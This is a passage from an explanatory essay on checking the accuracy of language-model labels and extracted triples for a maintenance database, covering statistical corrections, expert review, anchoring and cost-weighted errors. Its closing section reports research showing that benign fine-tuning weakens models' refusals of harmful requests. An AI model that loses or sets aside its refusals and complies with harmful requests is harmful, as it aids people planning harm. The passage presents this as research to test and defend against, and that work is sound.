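In practice, the main benefit may be protection from the judge's errors. The judge's uncorrected figure of 94% has a margin of only half a percentage point, and the corrected estimate falls far outside it. When Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on data with known true labels, intervals based on the predictions alone missed the true value every time.

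The savings in those tests varied widely. The method needed 189 labelled images to establish that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, compared with 449 without a computer's predictions. A question about gene expression needed 764 labels instead of 900. The predictions came from specialised scientific models, so these figures are a poor guide to how many labels a language model would save when judging maintenance triples. The method is mathematically similar to the "difference estimator", a much older tool from survey statistics.

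The judge must not be tuned on the expert sample. If engineers adjust its prompt until it does well on the 400 triples, its error rate on them will understate its error rate on other triples. When there are few expert labels, corrected estimates for yes-or-no judges, and the intervals around them, can also become unstable, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

### Model labels in later analysis

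A low overall error rate can still mislead someone who uses the labels to compare groups. Suppose 30% of the work orders at each of two plants describe failures, and a model labels 90% of the orders correctly at both. At the first plant, all of its mistakes are missed failures, so the labels give a failure rate of 20%. At the second, all of them are false alarms, so the labels give a rate of 40%. An analyst would conclude that the second plant has twice the failure rate of the first, though the true rates are equal. Adding more work orders would narrow the margin of error but would not remove the false difference.

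Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated this kind of analysis with labels that were 90% accurate. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 40% of repetitions, instead of the expected 95%.

Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, replaces each label with a corrected value. Experts label a random sample of documents, each with a known chance π of selection. A statistical model learns from that sample to predict the expert's label from the language model's label and other information, and it never predicts a document that it learned from. Then, for each document:

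corrected value = prediction + (R/π) × (expert label − prediction)

R is 1 if an expert labelled the document and 0 if not. Suppose experts label 100 of 10,000 work orders, so π, the probability that an order is labelled, is 0.01. An unchecked order keeps its predicted value. If the prediction for a checked order is 0 (no failure) and the expert says 1 (failure), the corrected value is 0 + 100 × 1, or 100. The value is this large because the order represents itself and 99 unchecked ones. On average over many possible samples, the corrections cancel the prediction errors, and the analyst can use the corrected values in a regression. For a simple average from a sample in which every document was equally likely to be chosen, the method makes essentially the same correction as prediction-powered inference.

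Egami and colleagues tested this correction on 18 datasets. On a misinformation dataset, an older open model labelled 77.6% of 500 texts correctly. They drew many samples of 100 expert labels and estimated how common each category was. Confidence intervals from the model's labels alone contained the true share 0.6% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the corrected intervals. The typical error of the corrected estimate was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a hate-speech dataset, where the model was right only 35.9% of the time, the typical errors were 3.6 and 3.7 points. The correction therefore protected the analysis from a poor model's errors, but it saved little expert work unless the model was good.

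A larger experiment measured how often uncorrected labels lead to wrong conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on human labels and on model labels and compared the conclusions.

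The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. With GPT-4o's labels, the analysis reported an effect in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show an effect, the analysis missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. High accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 93% still carried a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion.

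The title refers to researchers' freedom to choose a model and a prompt. Someone who picked among the study's combinations of the two could have produced a false "significant" result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no true effect. A plant can reduce this risk by settling on its model and prompt before it looks at the results.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. Baumann and colleagues treated the result from human labels as the truth, although it too came from a limited sample, and a small difference in labels can change whether a borderline result is statistically significant. The study also used models from 2024 and early 2025. But its results support Egami and colleagues' warning that a high accuracy score does not make labels safe for comparing groups.

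The best remedy is less clear. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30–40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. But small samples seldom show a significant effect of any kind. Labels assigned at random gave false positives only 8% of the time and missed 93% of the real effects. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method reduced false positives to the intended level, but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. For a plant, missing an effect could mean overlooking a machine that fails more often.

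### Tests for replacing an annotator

Experts disagree, so a project may want to know whether a model is as good as another expert. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items that all of them have labelled.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares that person with the model. On each item, whichever of the two agrees with more of the remaining annotators does better, and ties count for both. Let a be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and b the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that annotator if the data show, at the usual level of significance, that:

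a > b − ε

The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is than the annotators. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts. The model passes the whole test if it beats at least half of the annotators. With ε = 0.2, a model could pass with a = 0.75 and b = 0.85, so a model that passes is good enough for its price but not necessarily as good as an expert.

Six models from 2024 took the test on ten datasets, three of which had expert annotators. Without examples in the prompt, no model passed on two of these three, and two models passed on the third, which concerned emotional support for young people. With four examples in the prompt, two models passed on one of the datasets where all had failed. Results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular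 borders.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test of whether replacing a person with a model leaves the group's agreement statistically unchanged. The model passed this test when rating films but not when judging political statements.

The latest version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), no longer requires the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35.3%). Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 47.3%, which somewhat overstates performance because each model had several attempts. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

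The researchers could check the test itself on one collection of images that came with separate correct labels. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test is meaningless when people barely agree, because even a model that answers at random can then pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only where human agreement is at least 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance. The journal editors who judged research pitches had a kappa of 0.047, which is far below that threshold.

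### Conditions for a valid estimate

All of these methods depend on how people choose the sample. Engineers may prefer to check the triples with the lowest model confidence, which is a good way to find mistakes but exaggerates the error rate. Design-based supervised learning can correct for uneven sampling if every item had a known, nonzero chance of selection, so it cannot correct for a sample that excluded all high-confidence triples.

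The rule of three also assumes that the checks are independent. If a model misreads a note, all the triples from that note may be wrong. If the triples from each note were always all right or all wrong, 300 triples from 30 notes would amount to only 30 checks, and a sample with no errors would support an upper bound of about 10%, not 1%. Drawing one triple from each of 300 notes avoids this problem.

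The estimate holds only while the inputs and the software stay the same. A new machine, a new technician's abbreviations, an updated model or a small change to a judge's prompt can change the error rate. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" examples shown to the judge. Too many "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. A correction calculated under one prompt would be badly wrong under the other.

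The estimate also depends on experts recognising mistakes, and their own labels contain errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives guidance on medical evidence, advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If engineers notice only 80% of wrong triples, finding no errors in a sample of 300 gives an upper bound on the error rate of 1.25% instead of 1%. False alarms matter more at very low error rates. Among 30,000 triples with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, about three are wrong. Engineers who mistakenly reject 1 in 1,000 correct triples would report about 30 more. Rechecking the rejected triples could clear most of the false alarms, but would not find the mistakes that the engineers missed.

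### Locating errors and finding omissions

If experts find no errors in a sample of 300 triples, a database of 10,000 could still contain nearly 100 wrong ones, and the engineers would not know which. The errors may also cluster in one category. If a failure mode accounts for 1% of the triples, a sample of 300 will contain about three examples of it, too few to put a useful bound on its error rate. To show an error rate under 1% for each of the rice mill's 20 failure modes, engineers would need to check about 300 triples per mode, or 6,000 in all, and find no errors.

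A single error rate also doesn't distinguish trivial mistakes from serious ones. In a maintenance database, a slightly wrong severity grade and a failure recorded as planned work would each count as one error. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* separates labels that are one category off on an ordered scale from those that are further off, because the larger errors usually do more damage to later analysis.

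The error rate can also depend on the unit being measured. If 99% of triples are right and each work order produces ten, only about 90% of the orders will be free of mistakes, assuming independent errors. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) deals with a similar mismatch in search engines, where people judge single documents but the score is for a whole query. The standard method could not handle this until it was reformulated.

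Engineers can't estimate how much a model left out by checking the statements it produced, so the 93% precision of the casting ontology doesn't measure its omissions. A sample of the failure records in Raj's database, for example, would not have contained any of the 99 that had disappeared. To estimate omissions, engineers have to sample the original notes. If they read 300 notes, find that 240 describe a failure, and see that all 240 are in the database, then the database probably misses fewer than 1.25% of failures. Sampling notes takes longer than checking triples, because the engineers have to work out what each note should have produced before they look at the model's output.

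## Expert review of each generated statement

Engineers can use a sample to estimate how many triples are wrong, but not to identify which ones. According to Premise 4, labels also let people find errors, and the usual proposal is to have experts review every generated statement.

Much of the appeal of using language models is their speed. Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models*, cite an estimate that a specialist could need two working weeks to process one wind farm's maintenance records by hand. They tried 11 models on more than 400 such records and concluded that, for now, models should assist human labellers, not replace them. But they compared the models mainly with one another and did not test how well people would catch the models' mistakes.

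### A review system for sustainability standards

*SSKG Hub* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete review system that turns standards for corporate sustainability reports into triples. These long, heavily cross-referenced standards set out what companies should disclose about matters such as emissions.

The software cuts a standard into overlapping chunks of 4,000 characters. Qwen-Max, a language model from Alibaba, writes triples for each chunk, with instructions not to infer anything the text does not support. The database stores each triple with its source document and, where possible, the page and sentence it came from.

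Several experts can review the same draft separately. They can edit a triple, add a missing one, or mark a bad one as deleted without erasing it, so that a colleague can restore it. They can also have a language model rate a triple as correct, incorrect or in need of improvement. The model quotes the evidence and may suggest a replacement. The system logs every action with the reviewer's name and the time. A "meta-expert" then reads the reviews, settles disagreements and certifies the result.

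He and colleagues tried the system on one document, a volume of climate-disclosure guidance for health insurers. The model drafted 73 triples. Twelve reviewers from the researchers' own team, with one to ten years of relevant experience, compared them with the source sentences. The final version left out 24 triples (32.9%) and kept 49, some with edits.

The 32.9% of triples that reviewers deleted included some that misrepresented the text and others that were trivial or repeated another triple in slightly different words, so the figure is not an error rate. The case study had no gold standard, so it cannot show how many of the 49 certified triples are wrong or how many of the 24 deleted ones were right. He and colleagues also do not report how often the reviewers disagreed, how long they took, how many triples they edited or added, or whether the model's verdicts changed their minds. Without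 a count of added triples, readers cannot tell how much the model missed.

The paper names automation bias as a risk and offers expert review as protection against it. But the reviewers started from the model's triple and could read a second machine verdict before forming their own, so their review was open to the same bias.

### A database of computer science claims

In *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop*, Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues (2025) worked with a database of 41 million statements, such as "support vector machine, outperforms, decision tree", that software had extracted from 6.7 million computer science papers. Their gold standard was a set of 3,600 statements that three senior researchers had earlier marked true or false, with a majority vote deciding each case.

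The software already filtered its own output, using a classifier to discard triples that looked implausible and ontology rules to discard forbidden combinations. But 34% of the triples that the classifier discarded were correct, and 35% of the thinly supported triples that it kept were wrong.

Tsaneva and colleagues tried nine ways of adding models, people or both to the original software. They ran each one twice, first on all 3,600 triples with simulated reviewers and then on 600 of those triples with real reviewers. The table gives precision, recall and F1, in that order, for the original software and four of the nine methods.

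| Final check | Simulated reviewers | Real reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Original software only | 75%, 79%, 77% | 73%, 77%, 75% |
| GPT-4o rechecks everything the software kept | 87%, 62%, 72% | 85%, 59%, 70% |
| People recheck everything the software kept | 93%, 71%, 81% | 81%, 42%, 56% |
| People settle disagreements between the software and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78%, 86%, 82% | 75%, 83%, 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdict stands | 74%, 87%, 80% | 74%, 85%, 79% |

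On the full set, GPT-4o raised precision by 12 percentage points but lowered F1 by five. Judging by the scores, it removed about 290 wrong triples and about as many right ones. When people settled the disagreements, F1 rose by five points, and they had to look at only 444 of the 3,600 triples.

The simulation overstated the human reviewers' accuracy, though. For each triple, it used a randomly chosen vote from one of the three senior researchers as the reviewer's decision, but that vote had also helped to determine the gold standard. Even if three people voted by tossing coins, each would match their majority 75% of the time.

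The real reviewers were four advanced doctoral researchers who had no part in building the database. They could open the source papers and search for others. When they rechecked every triple the software had kept, F1 fell from 75% to 56%. A rough calculation from the scores suggests that they removed about 50 of 81 wrong triples, but also about 100 of 219 right ones. Tsaneva and colleagues suggest that the reviewers did worse because they were less senior than the people who made the gold standard. The triples may also have been hard to judge. Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether "cloud service, acquires, information integration" is true.

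Sending people only the disagreements worked better. F1 rose from 75% to 79% after they settled 75 cases. But F1 also reached 79% when Claude's verdicts were kept without human review, and with the other two models in the study, the human reviewers added at most one point. Most of the gain therefore came from the second model. The models date from 2024 and judged the triples in batches of 100 without the source papers, so these scores are weak evidence of how much a reviewer could add to a current model.

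### Expert curation of protein databases

Biologists have been comparing expert-made entries with automatic ones for much longer. The curators of the protein database Swiss-Prot, mostly biologists and biochemists with doctorates, read the published experiments, reconcile conflicting results and link each piece of information to its source. Other databases rely mainly on software, which often labels a new protein with the function of a similar one.

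Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, compared Swiss-Prot with three other databases, GenBank NR, TrEMBL and KEGG. They chose 37 enzyme families whose functions were well established by experiment, and checked 7,255 entries against the known features of those families. An entry failed if, for example, the protein lacked the amino acids needed for the stated reaction.

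Swiss-Prot's error rate was close to 0% for most families, although a few had quite high rates. In the other three databases, the average error rates for the six superfamilies (groups of related families) ranged from about 5% to 63%. The gap was smaller for the terpene cyclases, where Swiss-Prot's rate was 4% and the others' were between 3% and 8%.

The tests seem sound. Schnoes and colleagues judged 1,155 entries in GenBank NR and Swiss-Prot to be wrong, and published experiments contradicted only six of those judgements. In a blind check of 27 proteins that other scientists had since studied, the tests were right about 26.

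About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR were "overpredictions", in which the entry named a more specific function than the evidence supported. The rice mill's database contains the same kind of error where it lists "bearing wear" for a note that mentions only a changed bearing.

These errors usually persisted. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random sample of 111 wrong entries in GenBank NR, 107 still listed the same function, three had been corrected, and one no longer listed any function. The share of wrong entries among new submissions also rose, from almost none in 1993 to about 40% in 2005, partly because software copied functions from entries that were already wrong.

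This is strong evidence that experts can keep a large database accurate, but weaker evidence that they can review machine output accurately. Swiss-Prot's curators start from published experiments, whereas a reviewer in a system like SSKG Hub starts from a machine-generated statement. Curators also concentrate on proteins already studied in the laboratory, which are easier to annotate correctly. Automatic methods have changed a lot since 2009, so the 5% to 63% range is a poor guide to their current error rates.

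Expert curation also produces lasting errors. GenBank NR and Swiss-Prot both listed the wrong enzyme function for one soybean protein. Another Swiss-Prot error lasted 20 years and spread to other databases. It came from a curator's interpretation of a paper that had characterised a protein incompletely. Mistakes in a trusted database can spread widely because people copy from it.

Corrections can also spread, so a few expert decisions can improve thousands of statements that nobody reviews one by one. Early experiments suggested that the human protein SIRT5 removes acetyl groups from other proteins. In late 2011, two studies found that it mainly removes malonyl and succinyl groups instead. Curators rewrote the human and mouse entries, noted the conflicting evidence, and wrote a rule that extended the correction to similar proteins in more than 3,000 unreviewed entries. The rule assigns the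 exact function only to proteins with the amino acids needed for it, and describes the rest in more general terms.

### The National Vulnerability Database

Staff at the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware, tried to have an analyst examine every record, whereas Swiss-Prot's curators don't try to read every paper. *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, 2026) describes how the database's approach broke down.

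The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database. Researchers and vendors report security flaws to a separate programme, and the database copies each new record within about an hour. Analysts working under contract then "enrich" the record by rating the flaw's severity, categorising its cause, listing the affected products and adding references. Security teams and their software use this information to decide what to fix first. The analysts mostly write these labels themselves instead of reviewing a model's draft, but either way no record is enriched until a person has worked on it.

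The analysts generally kept up until 2024. Their contract lapsed in February 2024, and enrichment almost stopped. NIST's managers had known since July 2022 that the contractor would not be eligible for the next contract. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had supplied about half of the database's funding in 2023, had also stopped paying. A new contract began in May 2024, but NIST did not have a fully trained team until November.

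At the start of June 2024, about 13,000 records were waiting. NIST said it would clear them by the end of September, which meant processing about 6,200 a month. The Office of Inspector General estimated that even a fully trained team with no other duties could have managed only about 5,300. NIST never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and by the end of 2025 the backlog was over 27,000. The auditors expect more than 60,000 new records in 2026, or more than 5,000 a month, so the backlog would grow even if NIST matched its best month all year.

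NIST told its analysts to analyse the most critical flaws first, but set no deadline for doing so. The auditors examined 226 flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and that NIST had not yet analysed. For 34% of them, enrichment took longer than one weekday, the limit the auditors considered reasonable.

In May 2024 CISA began publishing its own enrichment, which covered nearly all of the same fields. NIST did not use it until March 2025 because its system could not record who had supplied a value, so CISA's work would have looked like the work of NIST's own analysts.

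NIST was right that users who rely on a severity score should be able to find out who assigned it. But the delay came from a missing field in the software, not from doubt about the quality of CISA's data. By the end of 2025 the two agencies had duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work, which cost NIST about $200,000. A database that records the source of every value from the start can accept outside help without misattributing it.

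The auditors also questioned whether NIST needed to score every flaw, since scores depend heavily on who assigns them. They drew 72 flaws at random and had two of their three cybersecurity specialists score each one. The specialists completed 69 and gave identical ratings for eight, or 12%. The auditors did not test NIST's analysts, so this figure applies only to the auditors' specialists.

The measure of agreement is also strict, because the specialists had to match on all eight ratings used to calculate a severity score, such as whether an attacker needs a password. If two people agreed on each rating 77% of the time, independently of the other ratings, they would match on all eight only 12% of the time (0.77⁸). The auditors found similar inconsistency when they tried an AI model.

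NIST replied that the result showed why a central scorer is useful. It trains its analysts for several months and checks every score a second time to keep the scoring uniform. This may well make their scores more consistent, but the evaluation did not measure that, and two people with the same training can share a mistake. Maintenance records have a similar problem. Malyi and colleagues cite a case in which two expert organisations independently labelled the same data and obtained failure rates that differed by over 300% for some subsystems.

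On April 15, 2026, after receiving a draft of the evaluation, NIST announced that it would enrich only the records that meet new criteria. It will no longer routinely score flaws that already have a score, although it may still do so if the existing score clearly conflicts with public information or if someone asks. It is also exploring automatic scoring.

NIST accepted the auditors' recommendations but said their account neglected its legal duties and loss of funding. It also pointed out that submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Poor planning and lost funding clearly explain part of the backlog, so the limits of expert review are not its only cause. But when submissions grow that quickly, a team that handles every record has to grow or speed up at the same rate. The National Library of Medicine had already responded to the same pressure by automating MEDLINE's indexing and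 having people review only selected records.

### What reviewers miss

Reviewers still overlook errors when they have time to check every statement. *EduPanel* (2026) presents a set of language models that rate videos of teaching. In one test, experts checked the models' ratings, some of which were deliberately wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four, so some of the errors they missed may have looked like fair differences of opinion.

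Suppose reviewers with this record check 10,000 triples, of which 1,200 are wrong, and delete everything they object to. They would remove 528 wrong triples and 880 right ones, and the error rate would fall from 12% to 7.8%. If only 100 of the 10,000 were wrong, they would remove 44 wrong triples and 990 right ones. The better the model, the more a project needs a second check on its reviewers' objections. Factual triples may be easier to check than teaching, so these numbers are only an illustration.

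*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows incorrect automated advice, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem that the machine did not flag. A reviewer who accepted "bearing wear" would make an error of commission, while one who failed to notice that the model had left out a second fault in the same note would make an error of omission.

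The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. On many review screens, a reviewer can accept a triple with one click but has to type a correction.

Showing reviewers the evidence can help, but not always. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can make people rely too much on a machine, but reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A triple shown next to its source sentence meets that condition if the sentence is enough to show whether the triple is correct. To check whether the model missed something elsewhere in the document, the reviewer still has to read the document.

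### Anchoring on the model's answer

People also tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this with 410 crowd workers, who read excerpts from community conversations, for example about vaccines in New York, and chose the themes that applied. Some worked unaided. Others saw themes a language model had suggested, shown as a plain list, as a list marked as AI-generated, or already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

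The suggestions did not save time. On the New York excerpts, people took an average of 54 seconds per item without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although some of the extra time went to answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People with suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as people without them.

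The annotators adopted many of the model's suggestions, which changed how often each theme appeared in the final labels. When the researchers used these labels as the gold standard, the same model scored significantly higher.

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 items, and reviewers who see its answers accept half of its 20 mistakes. The reviewed labels will agree with the model on 90 items. A developer who treats those labels as the gold standard will report 90% accuracy, counting the ten accepted mistakes as correct.

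These were lay people, and many of the excerpts had several defensible labels. An expert with a clear factual question may be harder to sway. But experts also face ambiguous cases, where a plausible suggestion is likely to have the most influence. Schroeder and colleagues' results are a good reason not to use reviewed drafts as test labels, even if the reviewers are specialists.

Hiding the draft does not help if annotators consult a chatbot themselves. Labels that look independent may then contain a model's mistakes, and double labelling may not reveal them. Experts who err independently seldom make the same mistake, but two who copy a chatbot that is wrong on 8% of items will share all of its mistakes and never disagree. Their labels would look unusually reliable, and a similar model would do unusually well when tested against them. A project could check for this by having the same annotators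 label a few items under supervision and comparing the results.

### Judging before seeing the draft

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people then rely less on an AI system's recommendation. At the rice mill, an engineer who reads "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng" on its own would probably record a changed bearing and an unknown cause. If the form already contains "bearing wear", the engineer can more easily leave it there.

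Judging first can also reveal omissions, because the engineer lists what the note contains before seeing the model's output. But the engineer then does all the work the model was supposed to save. A plant might therefore reserve this method for its test labels and for failures with serious consequences.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo used the method. Its annotators labelled what a sentence reveals about its speaker, such as age or diet, before anyone considered a model's answer. A senior expert then reviewed some of the disagreements between annotator and model, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Duolingo chose this design partly because of Schroeder and colleagues' findings, but did not compare it with showing the model's answers first.

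*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* comes closer to a comparison, although it concerns labelling guidelines rather than individual statements. Two education experts wrote a guide for sorting tutors' remarks into 30 categories. Six models applied it to 6,595 remarks, and the researchers used the cases where the models disagreed to improve the guide in three ways. The six models then used each version to label 4,032 other remarks, and the researchers compared these labels with the experts'.

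| How the guide was revised | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | None | 53.4% |
| Experts edited a model's proposed changes | 53 minutes | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions about unclear rules | 179 minutes | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and explained their choices | 169 minutes | 64.9% |
| Experts revised the guide themselves over six months | About 300 hours, including labelling | 57.8% |

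Editing the model's draft achieved almost nothing. In the best method, the experts labelled disputed remarks without seeing any model's answer, and a model then used their labels and reasons to rewrite the guide.

This comparison did not isolate the effect of anchoring, because labelling took three times as long as editing and led to changes in 24 categories, whereas the experts had reviewed the proposed changes for only 12. The experts who answered questions also did not see the models' answers, and they spent slightly more time than on labelling, but accuracy rose less. So neither time nor hiding the models' answers can explain the whole difference. Deciding real cases may bring out rules that experts find hard to state in general terms. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* also covers only two experts and one project.

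### Sending experts the disagreements

The same study used disagreement between models to decide what experts should review. In a separate check on 825 remarks, the majority answer of three models became less accurate as the models disagreed more. The real reviewers of the computer science database also did best when they saw only disputed triples. Duolingo instead compared a model's answers with its own older human labels, and chose about two disputed cases for relabelling for every undisputed one.

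The weakness of this method is that reviewers never see some of the errors. In the larger computer science experiment, 22% of the triples in the database were still wrong after the simulated reviewers had settled every disagreement with Claude. That is about 400 triples, judging by the scores. Reviewers had looked at only 444 triples, so they must never have seen most of the remaining errors. For each of these, either the software and the model had made the same mistake, or the triple had skipped the extra check because it came from many papers.

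If experts review only the disputed statements, their review won't show how many errors remain among the undisputed ones. The project can estimate that number by having them also review a random sample of the undisputed statements. This sample can be much smaller than the disputed group, as long as the project corrects for the uneven sampling.

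## Whether expert labels reduce harm

The fifth premise is that finding and bounding errors reduces harm. Whether it holds depends partly on what "safe" means.

Expert labels can make a database safer but a model less safe. A database is unsafe if a wrong or missing statement leads to people being harmed. For example, a mechanic might leave a failing bearing in place because no record mentions that it ran hot. A model is unsafe if its own behaviour is harmful, such as when it helps a user plan a robbery. The fine-tuning that teaches a model a plant's failure codes can also weaken its refusals.

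### Failure modes and effects analysis

Engineers have long ranked failures by their consequences. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to 1949, when the US armed forces formalised failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). The aerospace, car and healthcare industries later adopted it.

Analysts list the ways each part can fail, along with the cause, effect and severity of each failure. They usually rate severity from 1 to 10. One row in the review describes a failure of severity 6 in the motor that raises a car window. The part holding the motor's brushes bends (the cause), so the current sometimes reaches the wrong coils (the failure mode), and the motor turns too slowly and weakly (the effect).

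Many analyses score how severe a failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. The product can hide severity. A deadly failure that is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a nuisance that is more common and harder to detect scores 4 × 5 × 5 = 100.

### Equal F1, unequal cost

F1 reflects severity even less, because it gives every fault the same weight. Suppose the rice mill's notes describe 990 minor faults and 10 overheated bearings, which can ignite grain dust. Two extractors that each record 1,000 faults and get 900 right both have a precision, recall and F1 of 90%, regardless of how many overheated bearings each one misses.

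The expected cost of an extractor's errors is a sum over the types of error:

expected cost = sum of (number of errors × chance that each causes harm × cost of the harm)

Suppose a missed minor fault always costs $200 in extra repairs, a false record costs $50 in wasted inspection, and a missed overheated bearing has a 5% chance of starting a fire that costs $2 million. The expected cost of missing the bearing is then $100,000.

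| | Extractor A | Extractor B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor faults missed, of 990 | 100 | 92 |
| Overheated bearings missed, of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| False records | 100 | 100 |
| F1 | 90% | 90% |
| Expected cost | $25,000 | $823,400 |

Extractor B costs about 33 times as much as A, but staff who mostly see routine records might prefer it because it finds slightly more of the minor faults. Whatever the exact prices, A is better as long as missing an overheated bearing costs more than missing a minor fault. Macro-F1, which exposed weak results on rare categories in the failure-mode experiment, would show some of the difference here, but it would give a rare trivial fault the same weight as a rare deadly one.

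### Aiming labels at severe faults

The same arithmetic shows where an expert's time is best spent. Reading a note is worthwhile if:

chance of a missed fault × chance that the expert catches it × expected cost of missing it > cost of reading the note

If it costs $5 to have an engineer read a note, and the engineer catches 80% of the faults the model missed, checking for minor faults is worth the money only when the chance of a missed one is above about 3%. Checking for overheated bearings is worth it even when the chance is as low as 1 in 16,000. An engineer should therefore read a note if the model might have missed an overheated bearing, even when the model has almost certainly handled the note correctly.

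A plant could pick the most severe failure modes from its FMEA table and search the original notes for words such as "hot", "smell" or "smoke". Engineers would label every note they found and use some for training and others for testing. A random sample alone would contain too few notes about overheated bearings to measure how often the model misses them. The engineers would still need some randomly chosen notes to find dangerous faults described without those words.

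Younus and colleagues report that FMEA is laborious and open to analysts' biases, that it becomes speculative for new technology with no failure history, and that it often misses unexpected interactions between parts. Experts who use an FMEA table to decide what to label will miss whatever the table omits. Experts also differ in the severity scores they assign, as the auditors of the National Vulnerability Database found.

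Finding an error prevents harm only if someone acts differently as a result. According to the review, companies often treat FMEA as a compliance exercise. A correct label can also arrive too late, as it did for some of the software flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The casting, failure-mode and wind turbine projects measured agreement or approval, not breakdowns or injuries. The case that labels prevent accidents therefore rests mainly on reasoning like the calculation above, which depends on the accuracy of its inputs.

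### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new examples are harmless. They suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might conflict with training it to refuse.

A much larger test followed in November 2026. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. They gave each version 288 harmful requests and had two language models judge the answers. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

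How much training weakened refusals depended on the kind of data. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 versions of the seven main models that were trained using a small set of added parameters. Two other instruction collections weakened refusals in 18 and 15 of the 21 versions. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, but the mathematics problems raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Training all of a model's parameters did more damage than training a small added set.

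Cao and colleagues also fitted a simple classifier to the original models' internal states to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, it still separated the two almost perfectly, even in models that complied with most harmful requests. Just before the answer began, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The internal states still contained the distinction, so its loss does not explain the weakened refusals. However, the classifier cannot show whether the models use it.

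Labels for casting terms or failure codes look more like exam questions than general instructions, because the answers are short and follow a fixed form. Fine-tuning on them may therefore carry less risk, but the exception in mathematics is a good reason to test. A plant can do this by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and comparing the results. Weakened refusals matter less in software that only converts work orders into triples than in an assistant that answers staff questions.

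### Adding safety training back

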